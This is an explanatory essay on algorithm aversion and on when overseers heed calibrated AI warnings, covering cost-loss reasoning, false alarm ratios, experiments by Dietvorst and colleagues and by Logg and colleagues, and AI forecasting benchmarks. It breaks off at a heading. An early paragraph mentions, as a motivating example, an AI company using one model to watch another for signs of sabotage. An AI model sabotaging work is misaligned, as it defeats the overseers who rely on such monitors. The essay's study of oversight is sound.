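# Algorithm aversion after visible errors and its cost for heeding AI warnings

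## Calibrated alerts, false alarms and when a warning is worth acting on

Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to choose a human's judgment over a more accurate algorithm's, especially after seeing the algorithm err. It could matter a good deal where AI systems give warnings. A hospital may run software that flags patients who might be about to deteriorate, and an AI company may use one model to watch another for signs of sabotage. In both cases the software sends an alert, a message that a harmful event is likely enough to justify attention or action, and a person, called the overseer, decides whether to act on it.

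Most serious harms are rare, so even a very good alert will usually be about something that doesn't happen. If a system gives a 15% chance of harm and its probabilities are accurate, no harm follows about 17 times in 20, and the overseer mostly sees warnings that came to nothing. Researchers disagree about whether overseers respond by discounting the alerts, which means giving them less weight than their record warrants. To follow the disagreement, one needs to know what a good record of alerts looks like and when a warning that will probably turn out "false" is still worth acting on.

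### What people mean by an error

A source of forecasts is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies: events that it gives 15% happen about 15% of the time, and events that it gives 60% happen about 60% of the time. To check this, one collects many forecasts, groups them by stated probability, and compares each group's probability with the share of events that came about. On a graph with stated probability along the bottom and observed frequency up the side, the points for a calibrated source lie on the diagonal. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a benchmark of language models' football predictions, includes a check of this sort on the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. The curves broadly followed the diagonal, with departures in several ranges but no consistent bias. (Each curve averaged the forecasts of seven model versions. Averaging tends to smooth out individual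 quirks, so any one of the seven could be worse calibrated than the average.)

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so nobody can check it on a single forecast unless that forecast was 0% or 100%. If a patient is given a 15% chance of collapse, either outcome fits the forecast, though collapse should happen less often.

Everyday talk about errors is confusing because "the system was wrong" can express at least three complaints. Often people mean only that the outcome wasn't what they expected, as when an alert came, they took precautions, and no harm followed. This is a visible error, meaning that the user sees an outcome that differs from what the alert led them to expect, though the forecast may have been sound.

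An alert system is miscalibrated when its stated probabilities don't match how often harm follows. If harm follows only 3% of the alerts that carry a 15% probability, the system overstates the danger fivefold, and the overseer has good reason to discount its alerts. But it takes a long record to detect this. Even a calibrated system that sends ten independent alerts at 15% has about a one-in-five chance of seeing no harm after any of them, so ten harmless alerts in a row are weak evidence of miscalibration.

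Forecasts can also fail to tell risky cases from safe ones, which forecasters call poor discrimination. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. By contrast, the football models reported their overall confidence in each forecast alongside their probabilities, and this confidence did separate easy matches from hard ones. The likeliest outcome came true in 49.8% of matches in the least confident group of forecasts and 73.1% in the most confident group. *LLM-SoccerArena* cautions, however, that this confidence is not a calibrated probability of being right.

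An overseer who doesn't distinguish between these complaints will penalise a source for honestly giving probabilities below 100%, which is most of what a good source of warnings does.

### The cost-loss rule and the price of a wolf

Whether to act on a warning depends on the stakes as well as on the probability. Meteorologists have a simple model for this, with roots in the 1920s. Suppose that a precaution costs C and that, without the precaution, the harmful event would cause a loss L. Someone who takes the precaution pays C whether or not the event comes. Someone who does nothing pays nothing if all goes well and L if the event comes; when the event has probability p, that is an expected cost of pL. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

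C < pL, or equivalently p > C/L.

The cost-loss ratio, C/L, is the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, acting is worthwhile whenever the probability of the loss is above 10%. Someone who follows this rule should expect that the precaution will often turn out to be unnecessary.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable, in which villagers respond to a shepherd boy's two or three false alarms, then ignore him when a wolf does come and lose the flock. The traditional moral is that nobody believes a liar even when he tells the truth. Roulston and Smith wondered whether this was too hard on the boy, whose mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

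Roulston and Smith put prices on the story of the boy who cried wolf. Six villagers who each give up an hour's work at $10 an hour lose $60. A wolf that takes "several" sheep, which they set at three, costs the village $600 at $200 a head. The cost-loss ratio is 60/600, or 0.1, so the boy should have cried out whenever he believed the chance of a wolf was above 10%. If his probabilities were reliable, as many as 90% of his cries could then have been false alarms. The villagers stopped responding at about 67%, or two false cries for every true one.

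The prices are rough, but they would have to be quite different to justify the villagers' decision to stay at home. If one cry in three is true and answering costs $60, staying at home makes sense only when a wolf would do less than $180 of damage, which is less than the price of one sheep.

If a forecaster warns whenever the probability of an event is above 10%, at most 90% of the warnings should be false. Some warnings will come at probabilities of 40% or 80%, and those will prove correct more often. If every level of probability came up equally often, Roulston and Smith's formula would put the share of false warnings at 45%. For rare events, though, high probabilities seldom arise, so most warnings are issued only a little above the threshold and the false share rises back towards 90%. Most alerts about serious harm will be of this kind.

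The false alarm ratio is the share of alerts that are not followed by the event. Roulston and Smith used the more common phrase "false alarm rate" for it, but apologised in a footnote because the phrase encourages people to think they can judge a single probability forecast. They pointed out that even perfect probability forecasts would produce "false" alarms, and suggested that people would heed warnings more once they understood this. The phrase is also ambiguous, because some writers use it for the share of harmless cases that set off an alert, which can differ greatly from the false alarm ratio.

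Roulston and Smith also concluded that a warning should state a probability, so that each listener can apply their own threshold for acting. Someone who shouts "wolf" without giving a probability has already chosen a threshold, and so has guessed everyone else's cost-loss ratio. A warning issued at a 10% chance of a wolf suits a village whose ratio is 0.1, but a neighbour with fewer sheep and a ratio of 0.3 would do better to act only when the chance reaches 30%.

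### Ten thousand cases

Suppose a system screens 10,000 cases, of which 100 will end in harm unless someone steps in. It raises alerts on 500 cases, with an average stated probability of 15%, and none on the other 9,500.

| | Harm | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 75 | 425 | 500 |
| No alert | 25 | 9,475 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Harm threatens in 75 of the 500 alerted cases, which is 15%, so the alerts are calibrated on average. They also discriminate well: harm is some 57 times as common among the alerted cases as among the silent ones. Yet the false alarm ratio is 425 out of 500, or 85%. (Anyone who divided the 425 false alarms by the 9,900 harmless cases would get 4.3%, and might describe the same system as very nearly free of false alarms.)

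If a precaution costs 1 and a harm costs 10, the cost-loss ratio is 0.1, as in the costed fable. Acting on every alert costs 500. Ignoring every alert costs 750, because the 75 harms then occur at 10 each. Heeding the alerts saves 250, or 0.5 per alert, even though 425 precautions are wasted. The 25 harms that the system missed add 250 to the total in either case.

Without the system, the overseer would do best to take no precautions, since the overall risk of 1% is well below the 10% threshold. The 100 harms would then cost 1,000. With the system, the total falls to 750 if the overseer acts on its alerts. If the overseer ignores them, the total is still 1,000 and the money spent on the system is wasted.

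Counting mistakes leads to the opposite conclusion. By that measure, the system is wrong 450 times, with 425 false alarms and 25 misses, while a system that never raised an alert would be wrong only 100 times. An overseer who judges by the number of mistakes will therefore prefer a system that never warns.

The saving assumes that all 500 alerts have probabilities close to the 15% average. That average could conceal alerts at 5%, which are not worth acting on at this cost-loss ratio. The example also assumes that precautions always work. If they prevented only half the harms, acting on every alert would cost 875 (500 for the precautions and 375 for the remaining harms), and ignoring the alerts would be the better policy. C also has to cover everything that a response uses up, including the overseer's time and the disruption to whatever the alert interrupts. Ignoring a calibrated alert therefore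 does not by itself prove algorithm aversion, because one also has to know the costs.

### Compliance, silence and weight on advice

Researchers' measures of an overseer's response include compliance, which is acting when an alert comes, and reliance on silence, which is taking no precaution when none comes. Roulston and Smith denote the rate of compliance by q and model how the value of forecasts changes when q drops as false alarms multiply. Reliance on silence is sensible in the example because harm threatens in only 25 of the 9,500 silent cases, about one in 380, and guarding against all of them would cost 9,500 to save 250.

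Trust in alerts and trust in silence need not change together. One overseer may stop answering alerts but still treat silence as an all-clear, which leaves them no better or worse off than with no system. Another may lose faith in the whole system and take precautions in all 10,000 cases, at a cost of 10,000, which is far more than the cost of never listening to it.

When people give estimates instead of making yes-or-no decisions, experimenters often use weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

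weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they keep their original estimate and 1 if they adopt the advice outright. If an overseer first puts the chance of harm at 5%, receives an alert with an estimate of 15%, and settles on 8%, they have moved three of a possible ten percentage points, so the weight is 0.3.

That modest compromise is sometimes reasonable, since the overseer may have information that the system lacks. But an estimate of 8% falls below the 10% threshold, so the overseer takes no precaution, just as if they had ignored the alert. To act, this overseer would need to give the alert a weight above 0.5, or about 0.64 if they had started from the overall risk of 1%. When a decision depends on a threshold, mildly discounting every alert can do as much damage as ignoring them all.

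### How good AI forecasts have become

This would matter less if AI systems gave poor probabilities, and until recently they did, at least compared with the best human forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters answers the same questions as AI forecasting programs, or bots. The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

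In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed the professionals by about 20 points a question, equivalent to giving the actual outcome a 49% chance when the professionals gave it 60%. In the spring of 2026, they trailed by 1.25 points. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, put the latest gap at 0.26 points, equivalent to 59.8% against 60% and far too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals still have some edge as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot. The gap also depends on which bots are selected, and a team of all 274 trailed by about 12 points.

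Results from other contests are similar. People and AI agents share one leaderboard in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition. In late August 2026, before the summer cup had finished, AI agents held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By mid-September 2026, an AI had won the cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

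The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on its benchmark ForecastBench. In July 2026 it reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI and 62.8 for an ordinary human forecast. The comparison is a little shaky because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later. The institute adjusts for this, but warns that the adjustment grows less reliable over time.

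On the scale Harford explains, someone who is always certain and always right would score 100, and someone who answers every question with 50% would score 50. A forecaster would earn a score of 68.9 by giving 68.9% to each event that went on to happen and 31.1% to each that did not. The best forecasters found so far, human or machine, are therefore far from certainty, and an overseer who waits for a source without visible errors will wait a long time.

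It is less clear how much of this skill carries over to warnings of serious harm. In the spring tournament, a third of the yes-or-no questions came out "yes", and typical questions concerned topics like Tesla's quarterly deliveries, so the results provide little direct evidence about events that happen once in a hundred cases. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, holds that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but leaves open how quickly their success declines on other kinds, such as what will happen if some condition holds. An analysis of about a million resolved questions on forecasting platforms found that collective forecasts generally matched event rates but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). Because crowds made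 those forecasts, they are only indirect evidence about AI. Still, anyone who wants overseers to trust alerts about rare disasters should show calibration on rare disasters, or on the most similar events with enough cases to measure it.

Even if the alerts are calibrated, researchers expect different responses from the people who receive them. Those who stress algorithm aversion expect people to abandon an algorithm once they have seen it err, even in favour of a human who errs more. Work on automation bias suggests that people follow a machine's output too readily, including when other evidence in front of them shows that it is wrong. On the cry-wolf view, false alarms teach people to ignore the source of the warnings, whether it is a computer or a person.

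## The view that people abandon algorithms after seeing them err

The phrase "algorithm aversion" dates from 2015, when Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* in which people bet money on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. The researchers wanted to explain why people often choose the human even though formulas usually predict better. A review they cite, covering 136 studies of human health and behaviour, put the formulas' average advantage at 10%.

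On this view, people abandon algorithms that err because they forgive human mistakes more easily. A driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late will probably excuse the mistake. If a satnav had suggested the detour, the same driver might hesitate to use the satnav again. Since every algorithm makes mistakes eventually, experience with one should put people off it, and could do so even when they have seen it outperform a human.

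### Four groups and a bet

In three of the experiments, participants acted as MBA admissions officers. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted each applicant's percentile among classmates on a measure of success that combined grades, classmates' respect and career progress. In the other two, participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population and the number of major airports. For each task, the researchers built a statistical model that used the same kinds of facts.

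Participants were randomly assigned to one of four conditions, three of which began with a practice round of 15 students or 10 states. In the human condition, participants made forecasts and then learned the right answers. In the model condition, they saw the model's forecasts beside the right answers. In the model-and-human condition, they did both. The control group skipped the practice.

Participants then had to bet on either the model's forecasts or their own. In Study 1, they made one choice in advance for ten more students and could earn $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. In the airline studies, they bet on the forecast for a single state and could earn $1 for the exact rank, less 15 cents for each rank of error.

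| Study | Task | Participants | The choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MBA students | 361, in a university lab | The model or oneself |
| 2 | MBA students | 206, in a university lab | The model or oneself |
| 3a | Airline passengers | 410, online | The model or oneself |
| 3b | Airline passengers | 1,036, online | The model or oneself |
| 4 | MBA students | 354, in a university lab | The model or another participant |

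Study 2 put everyone in the model-and-human condition and varied how the bonus worked. Study 3b repeated Study 3a with a larger sample.

Betting on the model was the better choice in every study. In the MBA task, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes was .53 for the model and .16 for people (1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none). In the airline task, it was .92 for the model and .69 for people. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the MBA task and 90–97% larger in the airline task.

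Even so, the model often missed. In Study 1 its forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so about 18% fell within five percentiles of the truth, compared with 14% of people's forecasts. Anyone who counted the rest as failures would have seen the model fail 82% of the time, close to the 85% of alerts that are not followed by harm when a calibrated system warns of a 15% chance of harm.

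### Seeing the model win

In Studies 1, 3a, 3b and 4, which varied what participants saw, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Seeing the human's forecasts didn't significantly reduce betting on the human. Across the five studies, 82% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts (610 of 741) saw the model make smaller errors than the human, yet the group that saw both was among the least likely to choose the model.

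Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the comparison without the other 18%, who had not seen the model forecast better, to check whether those people had produced this result. The difference between those who saw both forecasters and those who never saw the model remained significant in Studies 1, 3b (p = .002) and 4, but not in Study 3a (p = .111). The exclusion removed only seven people from Study 3a, so its result was already fragile. The researchers disclose in a footnote that similar studies run before Study 3a had given some weaker results, which is why they ran the much larger Study 3b.

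The size of the shift varied across studies. The reported test statistics imply a correlation of about .38 between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model in Study 1, and .23 in Study 4, but only .12 and .15 in the two airline studies. Participants reacted least in the airline task, where the model had its biggest lead, which suggests that the lead influenced them somewhat. But the airline studies also differed in their participants and payments, so it's hard to be sure that the lead made the difference.

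"Abandon" overstates some of these shifts. In Study 3b, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, most of those who had seen it perform still bet on it, though the share was lower than among those who had not (55% versus 63%).

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster, from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). The averages below are for the control group, which saw nothing, and the group that saw both.

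| Study | Confidence in the model: control → saw both | Confidence in the human: control → saw both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04 → 2.63 | 2.70 → 2.66 |
| 3a | 3.40 → 3.29 | 2.85 → 3.03 |
| 3b | 3.75 → 3.36 | 2.92 → 2.90 |
| 4 | 3.30 → 2.87 | 3.11 → 2.97 |

In all four studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen the model perform had significantly less confidence in it than those who had not. Participants who had seen the human perform had significantly less confidence in the human only in Study 4. So people seemed to learn more from the model's smaller mistakes than from the human's larger ones.

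In the MBA studies, people who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and the human, and in the airline studies they were still somewhat more confident in the model. But most people who were equally confident in the two chose to bet on the human. People seem to have needed to be clearly more confident in the model before they would bet on it. An overseer may therefore stop heeding a system's alerts without ever concluding that the system is worse than their own judgment.

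Pride could be part of the explanation, since in most of the studies people were choosing between the model and themselves. Study 2 gives this some support. When participants could earn the bonus by coming within 20 percentiles rather than five, they were more confident in their own forecasts (3.20, against 2.67 under the stricter payment rules) and less willing to use the model, although their confidence in the model hardly differed. Study 4 removed the personal stake by asking people to choose between the model and a stranger. They were more willing to bet on the model than participants in Study 1, but seeing it perform still made them less willing. Defending one's own forecasts therefore adds to the aversion but doesn't fully explain it.

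### Great expectations

One long-standing explanation for why a machine's errors count for more is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so any error comes as a shock. Stachowicz and Idzikowska (2026), in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, call this expectation the "perfect automation schema", a term they take from earlier work by Madhavan and Wiegmann.

Participants in the 2015 experiments expected far too much. The control group in Study 3b thought that the model would give the exact rank of 30 of the 50 states, when it actually got 6. They also thought that they themselves would get about 17, when people got about 2, so in proportion they overrated humans even more. Experience cut both expectations roughly in half. People who had seen the model perform expected it to get 15 or 16 states exactly right, and people who had seen their own forecasts expected to get 8 or 9. On this measure,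 participants did not judge the model more harshly than themselves. It is also unclear whether the loss of confidence was irrational, since some of it corrected expectations that had been too high.

Another version of the idea, that people pick humans because only a human might get the answer exactly right, does not seem to be the full explanation. In the 2015 data, participants thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction in every condition where Dietvorst and colleagues asked about both forecasters. Among those who held this belief, seeing the model perform still reduced betting on it.

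People may instead compare an algorithm with a target and forget to compare it with the alternative. In a later study described by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, once participants learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal, they stuck with human forecasts even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst interprets this to mean that people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough to replace it. An overseer whose goal is for most alerts to be right would reject every system that warns of unlikely disasters, even the best possible one.

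### Machines that can't learn

People might also forgive human errors because they expect humans to learn from them. In Studies 2 to 4, participants compared the abilities of the human and the model on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). They rated the human as better at learning from mistakes (averages between 3.7 and 3.9) and at improving with practice, but the model as better at weighing information consistently (averages between 2.1 and 2.5).

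These answers fit the explanation but don't test it. Dietvorst and colleagues included the questions for exploratory purposes and didn't test whether changing people's beliefs about learning would change their bets. Experiments that show people a system improving come closer to a proper test.

### A taste for being exactly right

The most developed explanation concerns how people feel about errors of different sizes. Being off by two instead of zero bothers them more than being off by 12 instead of 10. Researchers call this diminishing sensitivity to error. A simple way to write it down is to suppose that an error of size e carries a penalty of

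P(e) = e^α, with α between 0 and 1.

Suppose an algorithm is always off by 4, while a person is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The algorithm is more accurate, with an average error of 4 against the person's 5. But if α is ½, the penalty is the square root of the error, so the average penalty is 2 for the algorithm and about 1.6 for the person. Someone who weighs errors this way will choose the person.

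Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, tested the idea in nine studies with 4,820 participants. According to Chicago Booth's account of the experiments, participants would pay more for a forecasting model with a better chance of being perfect than for others with the same average performance and expected earnings. Given two models that did equally well on average, they preferred the one more likely to be perfect or nearly so, even though it was also more likely to be badly wrong.

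Dietvorst and Bharti's finding about uncertainty matters most for alerts. They gave people tasks of varying predictability and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. When the task was less predictable, any forecaster would be exactly right less often, and people were more likely to choose their own forecasts. Some did so even though they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

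Participants in 2015 reported the opposite of this last belief. They said the model had the better chance of being perfect, yet many rejected it anyway. Diminishing sensitivity may well explain why people resist algorithms in unpredictable fields, but it can't fully explain the original result.

More recent evidence supports the preference itself. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 studies of how laypeople make and judge predictions. In one, 250 people saw how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had, and predicted the number for the next flower. The mean was 3.2, the median 4 and the most common value 5. A forecaster who wanted to avoid large errors would have predicted about 3, but 68% of participants gave an answer within half a petal of 5. Confusion probably doesn't explain this. In another of the studies, about office workers' lunches,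 70% of those who got all three questions right on a short numeracy test predicted close to one of the two most common values, compared with 33% of those who got none right, though that second group had only 15 people.

Dietvorst also proves that when outcomes are separate values, such as whole numbers, a person with strictly diminishing sensitivity will always most prefer a prediction that is itself a possible outcome. In an alert where harm is coded as 1 and no harm as 0, a forecast of 15% can never be exactly right. Under the square-root penalty, a calibrated 15% forecast scores worse than a flat "no harm", with an average penalty of about 0.47 against 0.15. Squared error, a standard measure for probability forecasts, reverses the order, with 0.13 for the calibrated forecast and 0.15 for "no harm".

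Someone who judged alerts by the square-root rule would therefore prefer a system that never warned them of rare harms. This is an extrapolation, because Dietvorst studied predictions of a single value, often with nothing material at stake. An overseer who understands that 15% is a probability, or who is thinking about a dying patient, may judge quite differently.

### Silly mistakes

Perhaps the kind of error matters as much as the number. AI systems often fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, proposed that people judge an AI system as they would a person, so they see failure on an easy task as a sign of general incompetence.

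They first asked people to predict how well ChatGPT would do on school mathematics problems. The version they used got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for people, and did about equally well on problems people found easy and problems people found hard. But participants who saw it fail at an easy problem lowered their expectations more than those who saw it fail at a hard one.

Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. They collected pairs of answers that parents had rated as equally useless, but in each pair one answer misunderstood the question in a more reasonable way. For instance, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where in the car to install one is a more reasonable error than advice on brands of baby food. About 450 current or expecting parents saw the reasonable errors and about 450 saw the unreasonable ones.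 Trust fell in both groups, but the drop was 75% larger after unreasonable errors. When participants could choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, April 2026) gave the idea less support. In its experiment, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

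Average bids fell as errors increased, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who saw failures on easy diagrams bid about as much as those who saw failures on hard ones (23 cents against 25, p = .161). Errors on easy diagrams did have some of the expected effect, as they lowered participants' general expectations of AI more than errors on hard diagrams did. In the five-error groups, they also lowered the bids of people who seldom read or watch anything about AI. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate strange errors if the pattern is easy to see, as it was in this experiment.

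The bids also indicate how sharply people react to failures. For someone who doesn't mind risk, a bid of 27 cents for a 50-cent reward implies a 54% chance of success, and a bid of 21 cents implies 42%. The implied chance of success fell by only 12 percentage points as the share of failures participants had seen rose from 10% to 50%. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and some may have bid low out of caution. Still, the drop looks more like a gradual loss of interest than abandonment.

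A false alarm about a patient who is sitting up and eating lunch may thus reduce staff's goodwill toward a hospital's warning system more than one about a patient who looked unwell. The evidence is divided on whether such a false alarm would also change what staff do.

### Replications and null results

The 2015 view is that people use an algorithm less after seeing it err, and that they punish an algorithm's errors more than a human's. The 2026 diagram experiment, which used a modern AI system and real money, supports the first claim. It had no human forecaster for comparison, so it couldn't test the second, which is needed to call the reaction an aversion to algorithms in particular.

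Stachowicz and Idzikowska, at Kozminski University in Warsaw, compared algorithms with human experts and did not find the predicted difference. Their 212 participants imagined taking advice on an airline ticket, a winter jacket and a stock market investment, from either an AI algorithm or a human expert. In scenarios where they had followed the advice and it had proved wrong, their willingness to use the same source again averaged 1.86 out of 5 for the algorithm and 2.04 for the expert, not a significant difference (p = .188).

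Participants did generally prefer experts to algorithms, at 3.00 against 2.71. Even those who read that the protagonist had rejected good advice preferred the expert, at 3.95 against 3.56. This is a problem for the 2015 account, which holds that people turn away from algorithms because they have seen them err. If people prefer experts from the start, errors need not have much to do with it.

The study is not strong enough to settle the matter. Only 110 people read about wrong advice, and the reported standard errors are consistent with an extra penalty on the algorithm of nearly half a point on the five-point scale. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and participants read about one error at a time instead of watching a record build up. Nobody measured trust beforehand, so the study can't show how far trust fell.

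*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports another null result, from a preregistered experiment. Participants judged whether answers to economic questions were correct after learning whether the answers came from human economists or AI chatbots. They did not systematically favour the humans. According to Antoniou's literature review, early studies found aversion fairly consistently, while later results were mixed. But the experiment tested reactions to a label, and the 2015 paper did not predict that people would reject an algorithm they had never seen make a mistake. Before seeing any forecasts, that paper's participants were more confident in the model than in the human.

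Given these results, we can be fairly confident that visible errors will reduce people's use of an AI system, but less confident that they will reduce it more than the same errors would reduce the use of a human adviser. The best evidence for a larger drop still comes from the experiments that first reported it, which used simple statistical models and laypeople with no experience of the task.

### An overseer after ten false alarms

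Suppose an overseer has received ten alerts from an AI system, each giving a 15% chance of harm, and no harm has followed. This is only weak evidence against the system. On the 2015 view, the overseer will still lose confidence in it, and will lose more than if a colleague had raised the same ten alerts. They will then rely on their own judgment or the colleague's, even if they have seen that the system has the better record.

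People can abandon an algorithm after only a small loss of confidence in it. In Studies 1 and 4, seeing both forecasters perform lowered average confidence in the model by only about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. This brought it roughly level with confidence in the human, and at that point most people chose the human. If an overseer acts on a warning only when their confidence in it passes some threshold, a similarly small loss can stop them from acting.

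Unlike the participants, who always learned the right answer, an overseer may not find out whether an alert was correct. If a precaution works, the harm doesn't occur, so a correct alert can look just like a false one. An overseer who responds to 500 alerts, 75 of them about real threats, might see 500 uneventful outcomes.

In another respect, the experiments may exaggerate the danger, because they made people commit to one forecaster and give up the other, whereas an overseer can weigh each alert alongside other evidence. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later let people adjust an algorithm's forecasts slightly, which made them more tolerant of its errors and more willing to keep using it.

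The view also predicts that trust will start high, while the overseer knows the system only by its description, and fall once the false alarms begin. It should fall most where harm is hardest to predict. If a human watcher had sent the same alerts, with the same outcomes, the overseer should still be answering more of them.

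## The view that people follow machines too readily

Other researchers worry that people follow machines too readily. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported experiments in which people gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's than to identical advice labelled as human. This tendency, which they named algorithm appreciation, can be sensible because formulas usually predict better than people. Automation bias, in which a person follows a machine despite other evidence that it is wrong, is always a mistake.

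The strongest version of this view is that people trust machines from the start, often fail to notice when a machine misleads them, and keep trusting it until somebody shows them its errors. If so, we should worry more about overseers obeying a bad alert system and less about them ignoring a good one.

### The same advice under two labels

In most of Logg and colleagues' experiments, participants made an estimate, received advice and then revised their estimate. The researchers calculated how much weight each person gave the advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). In the first three experiments, the advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm. Both groups got the same numbers, so any difference in weight had to come from the label.

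| Experiment | Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "people" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1B | Forecast songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 1C | Predict how much someone would like a potential date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 2 | Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Labeling advice as algorithmic increased the weight participants gave it by 0.12 to 0.16 each time, even in matchmaking. Logg and colleagues showed the matchmaking materials to 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgment and decision making. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would give human advice 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice.

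Another group of 52 people in Experiment 2 chose their adviser, and 75% of them picked the algorithm over another participant. But another participant is a weak alternative. Logg and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer a human expert to an algorithm, and their experiments didn't test this.

The preference shrank when the alternative was the participant's own judgment. For Experiment 3, Logg and colleagues used the airline task from the 2015 study of algorithm aversion. Their 403 participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, without having seen anyone perform. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Participants were about equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but they were more confident in themselves than in a stranger. An overseer who has already formed an opinion of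 a case may therefore be harder to persuade.

### Professionals who took little advice

Experiment 4 compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. Besides guessing the weight of the man in the photograph, participants estimated the probabilities of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and Britain formally starting to leave the EU before July 2017. The advice gave probabilities of 20%, 12% and 54%, respectively. Tesla fell just short, and the other two events happened.

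The online participants again gave more weight to advice with the algorithm label. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, less than the 0.3 typical in such experiments. Among people who received algorithmic advice, the online participants made more accurate final forecasts than the professionals. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals' reluctance to take advice made their forecasts less accurate.

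The evidence that these professionals resisted advice is better than the evidence that resisting it made them much less accurate. The accuracy result depends on three events, and the advice about them was not especially good. It would have averaged 0.68 on the error score that Logg and colleagues used, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. That is worse than the 0.5 that someone would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

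### Appreciated, but not enough

People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that the advice they received came either from an algorithm that used the answers of 314 earlier participants, or from one of those participants, picked at random. People would have been most accurate if they had adopted the algorithm's answer outright (a weight of 1) and moved halfway towards the single person's (a weight of 0.5). They gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the person 0.24, so they fell much further short with the algorithm.

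For alerts, this shortfall could matter more than the preference. The overseer in the earlier example, who started at 5% and received an alert at 15%, would take a precaution only if they gave the alert a weight above 0.5. None of the average weights in the table above exceeds 0.5, and the average in this further experiment was only 0.34. An overseer who behaved like the average participant in these experiments would trust the system more than a colleague and still take no precaution. Individuals varied widely, though, so some overseers would take the precaution.

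People rely on algorithms more when a question is hard. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked participants to estimate the number of people in photographs of crowds, and told them the advice they received came either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first of three experiments, labeling the advice as an algorithm's increased the weight participants gave it by about 0.11 for easy pictures and by a further 0.04 for hard ones.

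The difficulty of a task may affect people's reliance on algorithms differently depending on whether the answer already exists. A photograph contains a definite number of people, which a good algorithm could count, but nobody can look up whether a patient will collapse tomorrow. Dietvorst and Bharti found that people turned away from algorithms when outcomes were less predictable. Overseers may therefore not lean heavily on machines when judging rare disasters, even though these are very hard to foresee.

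### An adviser that is always wrong

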